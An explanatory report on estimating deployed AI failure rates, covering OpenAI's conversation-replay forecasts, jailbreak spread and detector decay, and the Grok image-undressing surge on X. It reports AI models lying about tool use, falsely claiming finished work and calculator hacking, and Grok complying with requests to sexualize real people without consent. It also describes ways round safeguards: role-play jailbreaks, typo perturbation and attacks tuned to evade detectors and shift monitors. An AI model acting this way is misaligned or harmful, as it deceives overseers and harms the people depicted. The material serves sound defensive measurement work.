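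For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that release, OpenAI also changed its comparison by having both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment, then comparing the two simulated rates. Faults that affect both simulations equally cancel out. Only two categories showed statistically significant changes. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because both models replay the same conversations, the comparison isolates the effect of changing the model and excludes any change in use.

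The two system cards also show how easily a change in measurement can look like an improvement. In the April card, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 0.056% (56 per 100,000) for GPT-5.5. In the July card, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 85% lower. When OpenAI ran both models through the July version of the simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment, so nearly all of the apparent drop must come from changes to the measurement. OpenAI said these changes also kept it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

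Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a single coding task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated session. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use and read-only network services.

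In September 2026, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. As with GPT-5.6, the result compares the models on a given set of tasks. If employees give a more capable agent longer or riskier tasks, its failure rate in real use could still rise.

### Variation while the model stayed the same

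Williams and colleagues also had to decide which weeks of old conversations to sample, since a long window covers more kinds of use but a short one is closer to current use. They chose long windows of about 14 weeks for GPT-5, four for GPT-5.1 and seven for GPT-5.2. As a result, the newest conversation behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts was 40 days old when the period for checking them began. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

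Their reason was that failure rates had changed a good deal while a single model was in use. They compared how much each category's weekly rate varied under one model with how much it changed from that model to the next, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little time. The median variation under a single model was larger than the median change between models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

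If changes in use caused the variation during each model's deployment, this would be strong evidence that use can matter as much as a new release. But OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during deployment, although the model's weights stayed the same. Williams and colleagues warn that these changes confound the comparison.

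Small samples are another likely cause. If the weekly rates come from the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, each week has about 27,000. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies about self-harm in about 5 per 100,000 conversations, or one or two a week. A count that small often doubles or halves by chance. Lying about tools, at 65 per 100,000, would produce about 17 failures a week, so a large swing there would be stronger evidence of a real change.

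### A test with much older conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. The collection has just over a million conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and the models were mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. By the time people were using GPT-5.4, these conversations were roughly two to three years old.

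Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, and about one in twenty missed by more than a factor of 11. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues put the average error at 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for simulations based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

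Old conversations can reveal failures that didn't exist when the conversations took place. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prompts from 2023 and 2024 about as often as it did in real use. The behavior came from the model, and ordinary requests were enough to trigger it.

Forecasts with an average error of 3× are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates in the study ranged over four orders of magnitude. They are much less useful for showing that a rate is below a limit. If a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 3, the real rate could be about 3 or 30 per 100,000.

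The forecasts were worst for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they report for all eight deception-related categories in their study, which include these six. An error factor can't be smaller than 1, so if 3.6 is an ordinary average, the average for the six can't be higher than about 4.5. Sheahan and Carroll may have calculated the two figures differently. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six categories, so the evidence that these forecasts were worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse they were.

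WildChat's contents make this weakness plausible. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user wrote only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task. People now use ChatGPT for kinds of work that hardly appear in WildChat, so replaying more of its conversations would reveal little about failures in that work.

WildChat's users were never a representative sample of ChatGPT's, so the difference between 1.75× and 2.44× shouldn't be read as the effect of two or three years of changing use. They found a free service on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and agreed to let others publish what they wrote. This agreement may have discouraged people from raising sensitive personal matters. It didn't discourage misuse, since Zhao, Ren and colleagues found a richer variety of potentially toxic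 uses in WildChat than in the other collections they examined. Both features could make forecasts worse even if the conversations were recent.

Separating the effect of a conversation's age from that of the user population would require conversations of different ages from similar users. OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, if it still has them, and compare the results with those from recent ones. Outsiders could use a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily numbers of conversations and users late in that period. The paper attributes most of the spikes to something other than real conversation and uses only the data from before September 2024.

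## The spread of jailbreak prompts and the ageing of a fixed detector

Attackers have more reason than other users to change how they use a model, because they need a new jailbreak when an old one stops working. Many of them share what they find. Developers often screen prompts with a jailbreak detector, a separate model meant to recognize attacks before they reach the chatbot. A detector trained once and never updated can miss more and more attacks as new ones replace those in its training data. In 2023 people posted jailbreaks openly, which let researchers trace how the attacks spread and how quickly a fixed detector got worse at catching them.

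### From discovery to patch

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest widely shared family of jailbreaks used instructions to play a character with no rules, and later families combined this role-play with other forms of deception.

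Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once, but 28 refined their prompts for over 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days and were shared by two accounts on average, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the larger ones. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms. A developer who watches only public sites can therefore learn of a technique months after people start using it.

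To see how long jailbreaks kept working, the researchers tried 55 of them, from the 11 largest families, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | Without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

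The rates in the first column are high because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model often answered even without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of questions without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

By November, adding a jailbreak made the model less likely to answer. It refused even simple sums if they came with an old jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves. Attackers could partly undo this by changing a few words. When the researchers put typos into 5% of the words, the jailbreaks' average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%.

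### A detector trained on one month of attacks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect a detector. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team had to relabel by hand. They kept only general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any harmful request, and discarded about two thirds of the 2,674 distinct prompts they examined.

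The other 3,000 jailbreaks come from a simulation of what attackers might have used each day. The simulation uses vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted jailbreaks up or down. The Internet Archive kept 188 usable copies of these counts. Piet and colleagues assumed two types of user. Novices choose well-known jailbreaks, with a probability proportional to total net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, and choose with a probability proportional to how fast net votes are growing. The simulation draws ten jailbreaks a day, each equally likely to come from either type of user.

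Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The older one has 900 net votes and gains 2 a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains 18 a day. Novices choose the older one 90% of the time, and experienced users choose the newer one 90% of the time. Each jailbreak therefore gets half of the simulated use, although the newer one has a tenth of the votes.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data, using a small language model from Meta, and then left it unchanged. Lowering such a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a jailbreak attempt, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every real attack, and a rate of 0.1% produces about one. They therefore focused on very low false-alarm rates.

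At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A developer could have reduced the misses by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label new prompts every week to retrain the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts as jailbreaks or benign, and the next version is trained on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while the self-trained detector and one retrained with correct labels each missed 0.3%.

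Self-training worked because general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new ones looked enough like earlier ones for the current detector to label them correctly, and learning from them prepared it for the next variants. It worked much less well when the first detector had only one week of labeled data. These are the shares of jailbreaks missed in that case, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining after the first week | Jailbreaks missed |
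|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Every two months, own labels | 4.5% |
| Every month, own labels | 4.4% |
| Every week, own labels | 2.7% |
| Every week, correct labels | 0.2% |

With so little initial data, retraining the detector on its own labels monthly or less often brought almost no benefit. But when the detector started with a full month of labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data.

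Self-training can also make a detector worse, because its mistakes become part of the next training set. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector that started with one week of data missed 2.0% of jailbreaks with no retraining and 2.5% with weekly self-training. When the team tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, the detector missed 2.2%.

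The self-trained detector performed worst on unfamiliar attacks. GCG and AutoDAN are programs that search for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests, and the dataset contains no examples from either. Piet and colleagues generated 2,800 prompts with them. The detector caught 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Further self-training would be unlikely to help, because the detector would label most of these attacks as benign and then train on those wrong labels.

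For such cases the team built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and tries these on a model. If the replies show at least five different types of harm, it reports a jailbreak. This method caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It needs a harmful reply to start, so it is better suited to discovering new techniques than to blocking them on first use.

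Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also found that an unfamiliar technique can defeat a detector at once. LlamaGuard, a widely used detector from Meta, blocked 72% of 100 harmful prompts in plain language. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them, so its miss rate rose from 28% to as high as 88%. Their own detector, which flags unusual prompts and learns from them, needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against each new attack.

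### From missed prompts to a failure rate

A miss rate measures the detector, while a safety claim usually concerns the whole service. If a failure is a jailbreak attempt that gets past the detector and obtains the forbidden content, then

failures per conversation = attempts per conversation × share missed × share of missed attempts that succeed

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains an attempt and that half of the missed attempts succeed. These two figures are invented, and the miss rates come from Piet and colleagues. The failure rate at the start is

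0.001 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1 per million conversations

and nine months later it is

0.001 × 0.055 × 0.5 = 27.5 per million

The detector now catches 94.5% of attacks, down from 99.8%. Failures come from the attacks it misses, and that share has risen 27.5-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. If attempts also double, the failure rate rises to 55 per million, which is 55 times its original level. The doubling is a mix effect because hostile use now makes up a larger share of all use, while the higher miss rate raises the failure rate within hostile use.

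Patches to the chatbot itself can offset some of the 27.5-fold rise. If the success rate fell as much as it did for GPT-3.5 between March and November 2023, from 68.5% to 10.3%, the rise would shrink to about fourfold. If the prompts contained typos, the rise would be about 16-fold. Both figures are probably too low, because the attacks that a detector misses are often new ones that the developer hasn't patched either.

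Suppose half of all attempts use old jailbreaks and half use new ones. The detector misses 0.2% of the old ones, and 10% of them would succeed without it. It misses 10.8% of the new ones, and 70% of those would succeed without it. Multiplying the average miss rate (5.5%) by the average success rate (40%) gives a failure rate of 2.2% per attempt, but the correct figure is 3.8%, because nearly all the missed attempts use new jailbreaks, which succeed more often. The last term in the formula therefore has to be the success rate among missed attempts, which an assessor can't get from tests on a standard list of jailbreaks.

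The 27.5-fold rise is a rough figure. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a miss rate of 0.2% corresponds to less than one missed prompt, and 5.5% to about 21. With two misses in the early month, the rise would have been about 11-fold. The prompts are also not independent. The 3,000 simulated ones use only 76 different jailbreaks, so a single technique can account for a cluster of misses.

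Nobody observed which jailbreaks attackers used, and votes are an imperfect substitute because people may vote for a jailbreak they try once, or use one without voting. Shen and colleagues also report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If few new jailbreaks appeared there afterward, the later months of the simulation mostly show old ones gaining and losing popularity, and real attacks may have changed faster.

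Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who can see which prompts get through can keep altering a jailbreak until it gets through too. The study excluded jailbreaks that take several turns or serve only one harmful purpose, and these may change at a different pace. Its results show that a fixed detector can become much less useful within a year, but they don't give a rate of decline that a developer could apply to another service.

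### Noticing a change without labels

A developer rarely knows a detector's current miss rate, because nobody has labeled the attacks that got through. The developer can instead watch the detector's scores for signs that the incoming prompts have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four safety classifiers, models that rate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and finds the threshold at which the share of scores above it differs most between the two. For example, if 5% of the reference scores were above 0.5 and 45% of the recent ones are, the difference at that threshold is 40 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a limit set using normal traffic.

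Leong built test streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

Real traffic would be harder to monitor. The tests switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so an alarm could mean only that more people were asking for harmful things. Leong notes that the tests do not measure loss of accuracy. When the harmless prompts came from a more varied mix of sources, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In a simulation that mixed in changed prompts at a constant rate, the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time only once they reached 20% of traffic.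 A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect them at 4% of traffic, but that is 40 times the attack rate of one in 1,000 used above.

The monitor also fails against attacks optimized to get a safe score from the classifier. These attacks look like ordinary traffic, and the monitor on the targeted classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier that the attacker had not targeted flagged 37 of 49 such prompts. But when the attacker targeted both classifiers, both gave safe scores on 11 of 20 prompts.

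*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of telling whether a series of attack prompts comes from a known method or a new one. For each known method, its system measures how unusual the chatbot's internal representation of each prompt would be. It averages the results over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly three times in a row. This system detected 45.8% of the new sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to existing defenses raised the share of successful attacks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain is useful, but both versions miss many new sources, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that attackers are still using the old methods.

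### Newer safeguards

Recent evidence comes mostly from experts who try to break a system's safeguards, and it shows how hard jailbreaks are to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers searched each system for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique for the first system, and over seven hours and a new technique for the second. The institute attributes the difference to extra layers of safeguards and faster patching. It found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks.

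The improvement varies by type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse. According to the December report, jailbreaks for other kinds of harm are often much easier to find. By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop one for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

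An attacker without the testers' access or expertise would probably take much longer than they did. In one collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased safeguard prototypes, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. But even if an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, someone else may be able to copy it in seconds. A longer search delays new techniques, but it doesn't determine how many people use one once it is public or how long the developer takes to block it.

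Costs also differ greatly between models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200. That result covers only known techniques. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours.

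FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Stronger safeguards at one company may therefore lead to more attacks on a competitor's model, and that model's failure rate would rise even if the competitor had changed nothing.

Developers can't expect to finish this work. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt, so it doesn't give a failure rate. To make new jailbreaks too expensive for attackers, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continually, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

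The industry is also working on a common way to rate individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The draft scores a jailbreak on how easy it is to find and to use, how widely it applies, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do by other means. As other tools improve, the same jailbreak can get a lower score even if the prompt and the model stay the same.

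None of these newer figures measures one deployed detector's miss rate over several months, as Piet and colleagues did with data from 2023. They show that the best safeguards have made new jailbreaks harder to find, which should slow the arrival of new techniques. To learn whether the failure rate has fallen too, a developer would need to estimate attempts, misses and successes from recent traffic, and repeat the estimate as attacks change. Even with a good estimate, a developer could not completely fix an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't patch copies that other people already have.

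## Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

A harmful use of the chatbot Grok took off within days, whereas ChatGPT's mix of uses changed over years and jailbreaks spread over weeks or months. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where it has a public account. Users could reply to anyone's photo and tell Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Around New Year 2026, users flooded it with requests to undress women. Because the images were public, outsiders could count and classify them, which they can't do with private ChatGPT conversations.

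### The surge and the restrictions

People had used the account this way for months. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a May 2025 news report on the practice. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes sexually explicit deepfakes of real people from that summer onward. On December 29, X introduced a one-click feature for altering real photos on the platform, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

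Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis of data from a company that collects posts on X (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Exposure, measured in images posted per day, rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to about 489,000.

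X then restricted the account twice. It limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (sources differ on the date), which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14 it announced a block on editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block also applied to paying users, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

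### The share of sexualized images

Three groups estimated the share of images that were sexualized, and all three used AI models for most of the sorting. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. AI Forensics published a second measurement in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

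| Measured by | Dates of images | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | Anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar, in a sexual pose or situation, or any image with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Jan 13 to 14 | Anyone in minimal attire | Below 10% |

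Only the final sharp fall in these shares was measured consistently, since AI Forensics looked for minimal attire both times. The earlier rise to 65% and dip to 41% largely reflect different definitions. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count for AI Forensics and CCDH, but not for the Times, which counted only women. A fully dressed woman in a sexual pose would count for CCDH but not for AI Forensics.

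The gaps almost disappear if we look only at women. In Bouchaud's sample, 43% of all images showed people who presented as women in minimal attire (81% of the images with minimal attire). CCDH's estimate included almost two million images of women, according to Newswav, or up to 43% of its 4.6 million total. The Times' figure is at least 41%. These figures give no sign of a large change in the share between late December and the first week of January, while the number of images was rising sharply. They don't prove that the share held steady, because the definitions still differ and the Times' estimate is deliberately conservative.

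The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Oh also put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%. If that share applied to those 24 hours, Grok would have posted about 190,000 images in total, less than half of the Times' daily average. Oh may have captured only some of the images, or may have chosen an unusually quiet day.

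Estimates for rare categories are even less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire who looked 18 or younger. Chance can't explain the difference, but CCDH's category was broader and its dates were later, so the difference is poor evidence that the share of such images had risen.

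None of these shares measures how often Grok altered someone's picture without consent. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes both edited photos of real people and images that Grok generated from text. A photo edited to show a woman in a bikini would count the same whether she or a stranger had requested it.

There is also no comparable share from before the surge. Bouchaud's sample comes closest, but its published 53% combines the four days before the new feature launched with the four days starting on launch day. If AI Forensics still has the dates of its images, it could publish a separate share for each period, though the earlier one may contain few images. The reports of abuse from mid-2025 show that the earlier share wasn't zero, but they don't give the total number of images Grok was making.

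X could have supplied a baseline, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026.

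### Harm per day and harm per image

By the Times' figures, Grok produced about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day during the surge (489,000 × 0.41). If the share had also been 41% in the nine days before, the earlier number would have been about 14,000 a day, and the daily total would have grown 14-fold with no change in the rate per image.

If the earlier share was only 10%, the daily number grew 58-fold, by a factor of 14 from the extra images and about 4 from the higher share. The extra images account for the larger factor unless the earlier share was below about 3%, so even without a baseline, volume probably increased the harm more than the change in share did. A safety team that monitored only the share could have missed most of the increase.

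### A new button and a spreading habit

The new feature became available on December 29 and Musk posted on December 31, New Year's Eve, so it's hard to say how much each of the three contributed. The Times' period before the posts includes December 29 and 30, when the feature was already available. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's estimates, which imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images from December 29 to January 8. The Times counted more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8. If that means between 4.4 and 4.5 million, Grok made roughly 120,000 to 220,000 images on December 29 and 30.

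That would be 60,000 to 110,000 images a day just after the launch, up from 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before. Volume would have grown two- to nine-fold after the launch, and another four- to eight-fold after Musk's posts. The 14-fold rise would then understate the full increase since before the launch, which would be between 18-fold and 38-fold. These figures are rough because they rest on a small difference between two large totals. If the two counts differed by even 2% for the same days, the estimate for December 29 and 30 would change by about 90,000 images.

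The timing suggests that the button alone did not produce the surge. Conger and colleagues also date the sharp rise in interest to Musk's posts. But a new feature takes time to reach people, so some of the growth after December 31 would probably have happened without his posts.

Grok's use in public threads would have helped the habit spread, because anyone reading could see the instruction and the resulting picture, then copy the wording. According to Bouchaud, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Jailbreaks also spread by copying, but here users needed no special technique because Grok complied with plain requests.

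*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found signs of such copying. It examined about 1,600 requests from a single hour on January 7, and more than half contained similar or repeated language. However, CIR collected the requests by keyword search, which favors similar wording. Of the 20 accounts that made the most requests, only six had joined X in 2025. Many of these people were existing users who had found a new use, like the ChatGPT users who turned from work to other things.

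In terms of the weighted sum, the button and the copying can each raise both the share of requests for undressed images and the total number of requests, without any change to the image model. A formal test for an abrupt change could date the jump in daily counts, but it couldn't determine how much of the jump each cause produced, because the two arrived only two days apart.

### After the restrictions

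The share of images with minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. X announced its wider block on January 14, so at least part of the fall probably came before the announcement. X may have started blocking requests earlier than it said. The limit to paying users may also have left a group of users with different interests, in which case some of the fall came from a change in who was making requests.

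The sexualized share of Grok's images doesn't measure how many people still wanted such images, because a refused request produces no image. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests are to undress someone and that Grok fulfills every request. The sexualized share is 60%. If a new safeguard then blocks 95% of those 60, three get through, along with the 40 harmless requests. The share falls to 3/43, or about 7%, although users are asking for the same things as before. An analyst has to count requests as well as images to see whether demand has fallen.

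The result after the block also depends on how "sexualized" is defined. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. One-pieces are swimwear, so these images would count as sexualized under CCDH's definition. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that the Indian outlet MediaNama saw the Grok account continue to undress women, and that restrictions varied between paid accounts.

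An average over the whole episode would not describe any of its stages. Suppose the 53% share held for all nine days of the surge, and for the next 21 days Grok posted 50,000 images a day, 8% of which showed people in minimal attire. The figures for those 21 days are invented because nobody has published the volume after the block.

| | Images per day | Share | Such images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
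| Surge, 9 days | 489,000 | 53% | 259,000 |
| Afterward, 21 days | 50,000 | 8% | 4,000 |
| All 30 days | 182,000 | 44% | 81,000 |

The average of 81,000 a day is less than a third of the daily number during the surge and about 20 times the daily number afterward. The average share of 44% is much closer to the share during the surge than to the share afterward, because most of the images date from those nine days, which made up less than a third of the period. Someone who used the 44% to judge the safeguards at the end of the month would put their failure rate at more than five times its actual value.

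### Grok's app and website

The figures so far cover only the images that Grok's account posted on X. Users could also use Grok's own app or website, where the January restrictions did not apply. CIR reports that after X put the feature behind a paywall, the website still made such images for people who had neither logged in nor proved their age. AI Forensics found that the website and app would produce far more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Futurism reported that the app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people on January 15.

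For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked the Grok chatbot for sexualized images and in many cases told it that the person had not consented. In mid-January, they uploaded photos of themselves and got sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. In a later round, they got them in 29 of 43 attempts (67%), according to Particle.news. With so few attempts, the drop could be due to chance.

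These percentages aren't comparable to the 53% or the figure below 10%. The reporters made only requests that Grok should have refused, so they measured the failure rate within one kind of use. The other figures are shares of everything Grok's account posted. The account's share could fall below 10% while the chatbot still complied with most such requests elsewhere.

The private channels also produce many more images than the account does. TechBriefly's *xAI details product roadmap for Grok and Macrohard in public video* (2026) reports xAI's statement that its Imagine tool had made more than 6 billion images in 30 days. That is 200 million a day, about 400 times the account's daily average during the surge. If one in a thousand were a sexualized image of a woman, that would be 200,000 such images a day, as many as the account posted at the height of the scandal. Nobody outside the company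 knows the real share, and the total may include several versions of the same picture.

The restrictions on X therefore left a large channel open, but it is unclear how many people moved to it. Showing that people moved would require daily counts of such requests on the app and website from before and after January 8, ideally for the same users. Without those counts, researchers couldn't tell whether a rise in private use came from people X had turned away or from people who had never used Grok's account on X. The harm also changes when the image is private at first, because the woman in it may not learn that it exists until someone shares it.

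Some of this material became public again. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such images and videos were available on Grok.com and linked from X. The companies removed them only after journalists asked about them.

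## One incident record, pooled and in windows

None of the cases above comes with monthly counts of severe failures and the exposure behind each count. The following record is invented, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A chatbot whose weights never change handles 10 million conversations a month for a year, and reviewers confirm these severe failures:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
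|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the 12 failures occurred in the first eight months and the other eight in the last four months. Someone deciding whether to keep the service running wants to know its failure rate at the end of month 12.

### Pooling the whole year

The pooled estimate is total failures divided by total exposure, which is 12 failures in 120 million conversations, or 0.10 per million. If the expected count were 19.4, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer failures would be 5%, so the 95% upper bound is 19.4/120, or 0.162 per million.

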